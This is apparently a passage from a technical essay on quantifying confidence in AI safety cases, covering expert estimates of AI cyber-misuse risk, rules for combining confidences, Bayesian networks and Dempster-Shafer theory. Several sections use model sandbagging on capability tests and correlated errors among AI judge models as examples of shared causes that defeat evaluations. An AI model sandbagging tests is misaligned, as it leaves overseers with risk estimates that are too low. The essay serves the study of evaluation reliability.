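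There were five exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. Seven experts gave estimates, but the researchers excluded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. These are the remaining estimates for the hardest exercise:

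| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | A | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | A | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | B | 37% | 38% |
| 7 | B | 38% | 38% |

The final estimates average 58%, but nobody in either group gave an estimate close to that. Group A thought the AI model would add about 47 percentage points to the 25% baseline, and Group B thought it would add 13.

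Group A settled on the argument that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought that few people know how to use AI well for malware development. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the exercise was to how closely it resembled a real network.

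The pilot revealed the disagreement only because it had two groups. Anyone who had consulted only Group B would have seen two experts agree on exactly 38%. Discussion can lead people to share a line of reasoning and any error in it, as copies of one model would. Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in the real world, and that more exercises of the same kind would not reduce it. They recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

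The pilot had other weaknesses. The experts saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. The scenario also did not specify how good the company's defences were or how long the criminals had, and experts asked about both.

### From single estimates to a total risk

In December 2025 SaferAI published a full method for building such estimates into a model of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. They break every scenario into four factors and multiply them:

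annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, given success at the earlier steps. The researchers first estimate all the factors without AI, using past incidents and statistics. They then pick benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts what each factor would be if an AI model could reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

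Each expert's best guess and range for each factor become a probability distribution. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the annual damage is. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves any tendency of that expert to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

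Because the four factors are multiplied, small changes in each can produce a large change in the total. If AI increases each factor by 50%, the annual damage rises about fivefold. If two experts' estimates of each factor differ twofold, their totals can differ 16-fold.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

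The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

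In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk could be less than a tenth as large. Nobody knows which group was more accurate.

The simulated experts' narrow ranges also affected the results. In two of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to *reduce* the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder attackers, but Murray and colleagues think the shape of the ranges contributed too. The method calculates the mean of a quantity as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the ends of its distribution and m is the most likely value. With a most likely value of 20 and ends of 10 and 90, the mean is 30. If a simulated expert keeps the 20 but narrows the ends to 10 and 30, the mean drops to 20, and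 the estimated risk falls by a third even though the best guess is the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish them so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree. In their models, they also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that the benchmark scores reflect those abilities accurately. If the AI were sandbagging, the risk estimate for every scenario would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an error would outweigh any other number in the calculation.

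### Asking about the shutdown

SaferAI's questions are about attackers, but the same approach could improve the estimate for the shutdown claim. Experts would need to know how much revenue the developer would lose, how strong the evidence of danger was, and who had the authority to decide. They could then separately estimate how likely staff would be to report the problem, how likely executives would be to accept it, and how likely they would be to act within a day. Past cases in which companies had to decide whether to withdraw a profitable product would give them a starting point, as earlier cyberattacks did for SaferAI.

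Asking several groups that don't talk to each other, and publishing each group's range, would also help. If one group says 60% and another 95%, an average of 78% would hide the most useful result, the reason they differ. If the more doubtful group thinks executives would spend the first day arguing about the evidence, the developer could hold an unannounced drill in which executives have to decide on ambiguous evidence. The next panel would then have some data.

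## How are the separate confidences combined into one figure?

At each level of the argument, assessors have to combine their confidence in several subclaims into a single confidence in the claim they support. The result can depend more on the rule used to combine them than on the individual confidences.

For the seven-day branch of the cyber-misuse argument, Barrett and colleagues used illustrative figures that give 48% confidence in detecting an attack within a day, 81% in revising the safety case within five days and 56% in taking the model offline within a day. Each figure already includes confidence in a sideclaim. For detection, they multiplied a 60% probability given the evidence by 80% for the sideclaim attached to that evidence.

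### The product and the sum of doubts

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules. Both treat the parent claim as established only if every subclaim is true. For two subclaims A and B, the probability of that is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

If the truth of A tells us nothing about B, then P(B|A) is just P(B). For n subclaims with confidences c1 to cn, this gives the product rule:

confidence in the parent = c1 × c2 × … × cn

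The rule assumes that the subclaims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby originally defended it more broadly, arguing that all the claims in a sound argument must be true, so an assessor judging one can take the others for granted.

The second rule starts from the ways the step can fail. At least one subclaim must then be false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If d1 to dn are the doubts, the sum-of-doubts rule is

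doubt in the parent ≤ d1 + d2 + … + dn

If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the confidence is zero. This rule needs no assumption about how the subclaims are related, but it gives the exact answer only if no two subclaims can be false together. For example, two independent subclaims with 10% doubt each have a 19% chance that at least one is false, but the sum is 20% because it double-counts the cases where both are false. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent.

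For the seven-day branch, the product is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0%. Barrett and colleagues also included the sideclaim that no time passes between the three activities, which lowered the product to about 20%.

The 0% is a lower bound and doesn't mean that the seven-day claim is false. The upper bound is 48%, because three things can't all be true more often than the least likely of them. If we know only the three separate figures, our confidence could be anywhere in that range. The product rule gives 22% because it assumes independence.

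That assumption is doubtful here. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and staff may serve all three activities. A company that monitors well probably also runs its shutdown drills well. The probability that all three subclaims are true is then higher than the product.

### Long arguments and thorough ones

Barrett and colleagues also worked out what 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require. The branch has seven components: three subclaims resting on evidence, a sideclaim for each piece of evidence, and the sideclaim about delays. If all seven have the same confidence p, the product rule requires p^7 = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum of doubts requires 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. The two results are close because, when each doubt is small, two components are rarely both wrong.

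Barrett and colleagues thought that about 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the branch, which is only a small part of the case. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the parts of six published assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. The six included cases for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider's machinery and for a medical ventilator. They averaged 144 claims and 110 pieces of evidence, so 100 components is a realistic size for a full argument. The table applies the product rule.

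| Number of components | Confidence each needs for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each has 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 37% |

With 100 components at 99% each, the sum of doubts gives 0%.

Under either rule, the result falls when we add anything held with less than 100% confidence to an argument, and rises when we delete it. This is partly justified. If a developer leaves out the sideclaim about delays, the figure rises only because the developer has implicitly given that condition a probability of 100%, so the longer argument's figure better reflects the developer's uncertainty.

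Splitting a claim into smaller ones can lower the combined confidence even when assessors have learned nothing new about the system. Suppose they are 90% confident in a claim and split it into five independent parts that must all be true. To be consistent, they should be about 98% confident in each part. If they give each part a customary 90% instead, their combined confidence falls to 59%.

The rules are wrong when an added subclaim provides extra support. Suppose the developer backs up its own monitoring with reports from outside security firms, and is 70% confident that these reports alone would reveal every novel attack within a day. If it enters this as a fourth subclaim, the product rule multiplies by 0.7, and confidence in the seven-day claim falls from 22% to 15%, even though the reports make detection more likely.

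Assurance 2.0 allowed assessors to correct such results by hand. Barrett and colleagues objected that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

### A different formula for each kind of step

Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They stopped recommending the old rules as the default because they had concluded that those rules always give a very low figure for the top-level claim and take almost no account of how the argument is built. For example, an argument's subclaims may deal with different circumstances or with the same circumstance in different ways, and the old rules treat both cases alike. Bloomfield and Rushby still find the old rules useful as a warning, since an unusually weak subclaim lowers the result sharply, which shows assessors where to look.

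Assessors still do the logical check first, but they now assess the remaining doubt by imagining all the scenarios consistent with what they know, each with a probability. The scenarios in which the parent claim is false are the concerns about it, and each subclaim eliminates some of them. Confidence in the parent claim depends on how much the subclaims eliminate together, so a second subclaim can raise it by removing concerns that the first left. The right formula for combining the confidences depends on how the concerns eliminated by each subclaim overlap.

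**Diverse subclaims** address the same concerns by different means. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in this claim, and static analysis gives 90%. Adding the two would count the concerns that both eliminate twice, so we subtract the overlap. If the two methods are independent, the overlap is c1 × c2:

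confidence in the parent = c1 + c2 − c1 × c2

This is the same as multiplying the doubts. Here, 5% × 10% is 0.5%, so the confidence is 99.5%.

The formula also corrects the monitoring example. The developer's own monitoring leaves 52% doubt and the outside reports leave 30%, so together they leave 15.6%. Confidence in detection therefore rises from 48% to 84%, which raises confidence in the seven-day claim from 22% to 38%.

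**Partitioned subclaims** cover separate areas, such as different hazards, components or operating conditions. The formula is an average, weighted by each area's share w of the total concern:

confidence in the parent = w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + … + wn × cn

An argument about two hazards needs at least three areas, because the hazards might occur together. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, the second alone for 30% and everything else for 10%. Their confidences in these areas are 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average weighted by risk is 90.5%. They then multiply this by 99%, their confidence in the sideclaim that the areas don't overlap and leave nothing out, which gives 89.6%.

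The average can be misleading if the parent claim is about all the areas at once. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains that averaging is correct when only one of several cases applies and we don't know which. The average would give the probability that the system can cope with the next hazard it meets, but the probability that it can cope with every hazard is lower.

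The cyber-misuse template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, and its argument for the top-level claim requires the subclaims about both to be true. If we are 99% confident in the subclaim about conventional attacks and 80% confident in the one about novel attacks, the probability that both are true can't be more than 80%. The division looks like a partition, but a weighted average of the two confidences would be too high. It would be 93% if conventional attacks accounted for 70% of the concern.

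**Contained subclaims** arise when one subclaim eliminates only concerns that another has already eliminated. The weaker subclaim then adds nothing, and the formula is

confidence in the parent = the highest of c1, c2, …, cn

If static analysis found only problems that testing would have found anyway, confidence would stay at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to build such an argument on purpose. They keep the formula as a cautious fallback for developers who can't show that their lines of evidence are independent.

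**Cumulative subclaims** build on one another, and all of them are necessary. The formula is the general rule for "A and B", extended to more subclaims:

confidence in the parent = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day branch in this group. The revision subclaim covers the five days after detection, and the removal subclaim covers the day after the safety case fails, so they read 81% and 56% as already conditional on the earlier steps. They still get 22%, but now consider it exact.

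Multiplying the confidences is exact only if the assessors judged each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. For instance, successful detection would be a sign of a well-staffed safety team. If that raised our confidence in revision to 90% and in removal to 70%, the combined confidence would be 30%.

To compare the formulas, Bloomfield and Rushby apply them to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

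| Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Product | 61.2% |
| Cumulative, with 89% for the second subclaim given the first and 95% for the third given both | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, equal weights | 85% |
| Partitioned, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, depending on the combination rule. Better estimates of the subclaims would matter much less than the choice of rule. Even if we raised confidence in all three to 95%, the sum of doubts would give an overall confidence of only 85%. A developer who wants a high figure therefore has a strong incentive to describe its evidence as diverse, and reviewers should probably check that description before any of the numbers. For steps with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian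 network, a graph of which quantities depend on which.

### What happens when a sideclaim fails

After applying one of these formulas, assessors multiply the result by their confidence in the step's sideclaim. They may also multiply by a factor for the strength of the inference. In an example with one subclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby take 80% confidence in the subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95, which gives 68.4%. This calculation assumes that whether the sideclaim is true doesn't affect the subclaim's probability. If it does, assessors need to estimate the subclaim's probability given that the sideclaim is true.

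Multiplying also assigns no confidence to the parent claim when the sideclaim is false. This is reasonable for some sideclaims. For example, if engineers measured test coverage on the wrong version of a program, the result may provide no evidence about the version in use.

Multiplication lowers the figure too much when the sideclaim is about diversity. In the example with testing and static analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get just under 90%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so the developer would get a higher figure by leaving out the static analysis, and the new method was meant to remove this penalty for thoroughness.

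We can avoid this with the law of total probability. If the methods turn out not to be diverse, the developer still has the test results, which give 95% confidence. The overall confidence is then 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. This calculation works only if the sideclaim is about diversity alone, so developers should state any condition that would invalidate the whole step as a separate sideclaim.

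### When two tests can fail for the same reason

The diversity formula assumes that the subclaims are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the result can be far off if they aren't. For two subclaims at 49% each, the formula gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. They advise assessors who are unsure to try the alternatives and investigate further if the difference matters.

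Reliability engineers have long studied this problem in hardware. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines a common cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a specified time because of a single shared cause. A flood that disables both a pump and its backup is an example. Sandbagging is one possible shared cause in tests of a frontier model, and it can defeat two sets of tests however different their tasks are.

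Bloomfield and Rushby do not calculate the effect of sandbagging, but we can with an example. Suppose two test suites each give us 90% confidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 10% × 10%, or 1%, so our confidence is 99%.

Now suppose that sandbagging accounts for half of each suite's doubt:

- There is a 5% chance that sandbagging defeats both suites at once.
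- In the other 95% of cases, each suite has a 5.26% chance of misleading us for its own reasons. This keeps its total doubt at 10%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.10.
- The chance that both suites mislead us separately is 0.95 × 0.0526², or 0.26%.

The combined doubt is 5.26%, more than five times as high as before, and our confidence is 94.7%. Tammet and colleagues give a general formula for two lines of support that share an uncertain premise with probability s:

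c1 + c2 − (c1 × c2)/s

If the shared premise is that the model isn't sandbagging, s is 95% and the formula also gives 94.7%.

More suites with the same weakness hardly help:

| Share of each suite's doubt that comes from the shared cause | Confidence from two suites | Highest confidence possible with any number of such suites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | Approaches 100% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 99% |
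| 50% | 94.7% | 95% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

The error from wrongly treating evidence as independent grows as it moves up the argument. Suppose a cumulative step has three subclaims and a developer wants 95% confidence in their parent. The developer then needs about 98.3% confidence in each subclaim. Two independent lines of evidence per subclaim would provide that at only 87% confidence each, which seems much more achievable. But if half of the doubt in each pair has a shared cause, confidence falls to 93% in each subclaim and 81% in the parent.

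The size of the shared part depends on the tests. The standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating it from a system's design and operation. For AI, some of the best measurements come from studies of the judge models that developers often use to score tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

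If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 between their errors means the second is wrong on about 60% of the items that the first gets wrong. The three judges together carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, according to the formula that Hossain and colleagues use. These results come from judges rather than test suites, but they suggest that it is realistic to assume a shared cause behind half of the doubt.

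Using models from several companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the same benchmark, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges all from Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differ. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

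Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier judges. This raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. However, the three judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so less similar judges are useful only if they are also accurate enough.

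Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, choose an operation for each step according to how its claims are related, much as Bloomfield and Rushby do. When several sources support one claim, each source reduces uncertainty only if the sources draw on separate bodies of information. Otherwise, the method takes an average. By this standard, two test suites that use the same dataset would not count as independent.

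### What the assessor believed beforehand

Even if two lines of evidence share no weakness, the diversity formula can overstate what they show, because it doesn't account for the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence at the bottom of the argument as a posterior, which can be high simply because the prior was high.

Tammet and colleagues explain that the diversity formula gives the chance that at least one of two events happens, such as at least one of two alarms working, but does not fit two posteriors for the same claim. Bayes' rule combines those posteriors if both assessments start from the same prior and the pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false.

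The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so each posterior already contains the prior. If we multiply the two posterior odds, we count the prior twice, and we have to divide it out once:

combined odds = (first posterior odds × second posterior odds) / prior odds

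*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns of the same double-counting when someone combines the predictions of two forecasters.

We can apply the formula to Bloomfield and Rushby's example of testing at 95% and static analysis at 90%. The posterior odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1. With a 50% prior, the prior odds are 1, so the combined odds are the product of the two, 171 to 1, and the confidence is 99.4%. This is almost the same as the 99.5% from the diversity formula. Bloomfield and Rushby do not make this comparison themselves.

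With a 90% prior, the prior odds are 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 171/9, or 19 to 1, and the confidence is only 95%. The static analysis contributed nothing because it left the assessor at 90%, where they started.

| Prior | Bayes' rule | Diversity formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.5% |

The diversity formula understates the doubt by a factor of ten with the 90% prior, but overstates it with a 10% prior, because evidence that moves a sceptic to 95% confidence must be very strong. Developers who write an inability argument usually expect it to succeed, so a high prior is probably more common.

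A shared cause and a high prior can also occur together, and correcting for one doesn't correct for the other. With a 50% prior and the two test suites at 90% each, Bayes' rule gives 98.8% if the suites are independent. The figure drops to 94.4% if a model without the skill always fails the tests and sandbagging explains half of the cases in which a skilled model fails a suite.

Assessors could avoid the problem with the prior by stating the prior once and reporting a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. In the example with the 90% prior, the ratio would be about 2.1 for testing and 1 for static analysis. A reviewer would then see that static analysis had added nothing, which reviewers can't see from the original figures of 95% and 90%.

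## How can dependence and ignorance be represented?

The simple combination formulas take one number for each claim. That number can't show that two claims depend on the same fact. It also can't show whether an assessor who gives 50% has balanced evidence or none. Bayesian networks can represent dependence between claims, and Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic can distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence.

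### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities. An arrow from one quantity to another means the probability of the second depends on the first. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Software applies Bayes' rule across the graph, so an assessor can fix the value of one quantity and see how the probabilities of the others change.

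Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about testing ordinary software, with invented numbers. Engineers write a specification of what the program should do, then derive from it both the system and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. In the network, arrows therefore run from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from those two to the test result. The network also includes the specification's testability, meaning how likely tests based on the specification are to reveal a mistake in it.

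| Quantity | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Specification is correct | 99% |
| Specification is highly testable | 95% if it is correct, 20% if not |
| System is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| Oracle is correct, given a correct specification | 99% if highly testable, 70% if not |
| Oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification | 2% if highly testable, 1% if not |
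| Correct system passes its tests | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| Incorrect system passes its tests | 5% with a correct oracle, about 86% with a bad one |

Bloomfield and Rushby print 30% for the very last figure, but their results follow only if it is about 86%.

Only 1% of specifications are wrong, but they account for a third of the incorrect systems. A wrong specification almost always leads to a bad oracle. The oracle is therefore bad for 35% of incorrect systems, compared with 3.4% of all systems. The chance that an incorrect system passes is 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.86, or about 33%. An assessor who assumed that the oracle's quality was independent of the system's would use 3.4% instead of 35% and get about 8%.

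Now suppose the engineers check the specification's testability first and test the system only if testability is high. This check stops most of the wrong specifications. The oracle is then bad for only 10% of the remaining incorrect systems, and the chance that an incorrect system passes falls to 13%. (With the printed 30%, the chance would fall from 14% to 8%.) The check also makes a failed test more informative. A system that fails its tests is 59% likely to be correct without the check and 36% likely with it.

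Software can't derive such a network from an argument diagram. The diagram puts the claims that the specification is correct, that the oracle is correct and that the software passed its tests on separate branches. Its lines show which claims support which, but not that a wrong specification would probably make the oracle wrong too. Someone who understands the engineering has to add that dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise an automated method by Denney, Pai and Habli for this reason. The method turns each line of the diagram into an arrow, so the network has the complexity of a Bayesian network but lacks the links between subclaims that would justify it.

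The seven-day branch of the cyber-misuse argument may need a network, since the same staff and budget could affect detection, revision and removal. We can add "the safety team is well funded" to the network, with a 50% probability and arrows to all three. Suppose the three subclaims have probabilities of 78%, 96% and 86% with good funding, and 18%, 66% and 26% without it. Their averages are still 48%, 81% and 56%. But the chance that all three are true is now 34% instead of 22%, because they tend to be true or false together. This calculation takes seven numbers instead of three, and somebody has to justify each of them.

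### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers often support one claim with two separate lines of argument, called legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explain why one leg may not be enough. A run of 4,603 tests without a failure gives 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, if the tests are independent and represent real use. If we are only 99% sure of those assumptions, our doubt about the claim could be as high as 2% instead of 1%. More tests of the same kind can't bring this upper limit on doubt below 1%, but a second leg with different assumptions might.

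Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if the doubt left by both together is the product of their separate doubts, but they thought this would seldom hold for real arguments. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to examine dependence between two legs. One leg is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is formal verification, a proof that the program meets its specification. In the model, a wrong specification lets any program pass verification, and a bad oracle, which judges the test results, lets any program pass the tests.

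In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, but the network gives 4.5%. Part of the difference comes from the prior. The assessor was 80% confident before seeing either leg, so by Bayes' rule even independent evidence would leave a doubt of about 7%.

The network does better than 7% because, unusually, each leg in the example tends to work where the other fails. The specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle has a 50% chance of being bad, but the chance of both is only 10%, compared with 17.5% if they were unrelated. (The paper calls this association positive, but its figures make it negative.) Littlewood and Wright expect a positive association in practice, since engineers derive the oracle from the specification. The table changes nothing in their model except how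 often both are wrong.

| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt from testing alone | Doubt from verification alone | Doubt from both legs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (the published example) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (unrelated) | 13% | 12% | 6.9% |
| 25% | 13% | 12% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. Developers of language models could easily be in this position. If a company's definition of harmful behaviour leaves something out, the AI judge that scores the tests and the experts who review the results against that definition may miss the same failures.

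Adding a second leg to an argument can lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor starts with 80% confidence. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and successful testing alone raises it to 99.96%, but the two together raise it only to 96.7%. The assessor thinks only about 1% of programs are perfect, so a successful verification is surprising. A wrong specification would explain the success, so the probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.03% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the test oracle is probably bad too, so the test results lose most of their value.

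Littlewood and Wright don't know whether real experts would hold such beliefs. They found the example by searching the model's parameters, and some of its values look unrealistic. But they see the example as a warning against trusting a network's numerical output without understanding how the network produced it.

### Belief that stays uncommitted

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. The assessor divides 100% among "safe", "unsafe" and "safe or unsafe", and the last share represents what the evidence leaves undecided. Each share is called a mass. The belief in a claim is the mass that definitely supports it, and its plausibility is one minus the belief in its opposite. If the masses are 0.7 for "safe", 0.1 for "unsafe" and 0.2 for "safe or unsafe", the belief in safety is 0.7 and its plausibility is 0.9.

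Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their masses and keeping what each pair has in common. Suppose that two sources both give 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2:

| | Second source: safe (0.7) | Second source: unsafe (0.1) | Second source: either (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First source: safe (0.7) | safe, 0.49 | conflict, 0.07 | safe, 0.14 |
| First source: unsafe (0.1) | conflict, 0.07 | unsafe, 0.01 | unsafe, 0.02 |
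| First source: either (0.2) | safe, 0.14 | unsafe, 0.02 | either, 0.04 |

The totals are 0.77 for safe, 0.05 for unsafe, 0.04 for either and 0.14 for conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.86, which gives about 0.90, 0.06 and 0.05. The uncommitted part has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05 because two sources agree. If the second source had only repeated the first, the calculation would be the same and the extra confidence would be unjustified.

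### Zadeh's counterexample

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that discarding the conflict can have absurd results. The software tutorial *Zadeh Example* works through his example, in which one doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible. Dempster's rule discards 99.99% of the combined mass as conflict and scales up the rest, so the tumour becomes certain.

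The same thing could happen with a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill. If one team puts 99% on inability and 1% on sandbagging, and another puts 99% on poor elicitation and 1% on sandbagging, combining their estimates with the rule gives sandbagging 100%. The result hardly depends on the exact numbers. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* repeats Zadeh's example with 90% and 10%, and the minority diagnosis still gets 100%.

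One response is to change the rule. In the 90% version, Yager's rule moves the conflict to "any of the three", which leaves 99% uncommitted. Dubois and Prade's rule moves each piece of conflict to the pair of diagnoses that caused it, which puts 81% on "meningitis or concussion" and 1% on the tumour. For the original numbers, the tutorial uses a rule that assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and gets a similar result, with 98% on "meningitis or concussion".

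Others defend Dempster's rule and blame the inputs. If both doctors are completely reliable, the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only a tumour remains. To allow a 1% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, we can move 1% of each doctor's mass to "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives 49% to meningitis, 49% to concussion and only 1.5% to the tumour.

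*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that such discounting helps but argues that it does not repair the rule, because we have no theory for deciding beforehand when to trust the result. Haenni argued that Zadeh's example is misleading, but *DSmT* replies that Haenni solved a modified version of it. Discounting seems reasonable for a safety case because no assessor should be certain that a source is reliable. But a tiny change in the inputs moved the answer from 100% to 1.5%, so an assessor should always report how much conflict the rule discarded.

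Researchers also disagree about whether the results of Dempster's rule are probabilities. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) gives the masses a probabilistic meaning under which the rule still applies despite Zadeh's objections. *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Brodzik and Enders, 2011) describes a case with some conflict where the rule and the law of total probability give different answers. Brodzik and Enders conclude that we can't in general read the rule's results as probabilities. A developer who has promised 95% confidence would therefore need to explain what a belief of 0.95 means.

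### Subjective logic

Subjective logic builds on Dempster-Shafer theory and ties its quantities to ordinary statistics. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability we would give the claim without any evidence. To get a single probability, we divide the uncertainty according to the base rate:

probability = b + a × u

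Opinions can come from counts. With r observations in favour and s against,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

where W sets how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty and is usually 2. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 1, with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. With a base rate of 0.5, no observations give a flat curve, and 500 observations on each side give a narrow peak between about 47% and 53%. Both have an average of 50%, but the opinions are (0, 0, 1) and roughly (0.499, 0.499, 0.002), so a reader can tell them apart.

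In subjective logic, the masses 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 from the earlier example correspond to seven observations in favour and one against. Cumulative fusion combines independent sources by adding their counts. Two such sources give fourteen observations in favour and two against, so the combined opinion is about 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, compared with 0.90, 0.06 and 0.05 under Dempster's rule. Fusion keeps the ratio at seven to one because it uses the observations to estimate a rate. Dempster's rule pools evidence about a single fact, so agreement between sources moves the result closer to certainty. An assessor therefore has to know whether the claim is about a rate or a single fact before choosing between them.

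It is easy to confuse a component's success rate with confidence in a claim about that rate. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, assess a component that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. It found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, and they turn these counts into a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, before adding some uncertainty about the data. But 95.7% is the detection rate, and confidence in the claim should depend on what rate it asserts. These counts would make a claim that the component finds at least 90% of cones almost certainly true, and a claim that it finds at least 99% almost certainly false.

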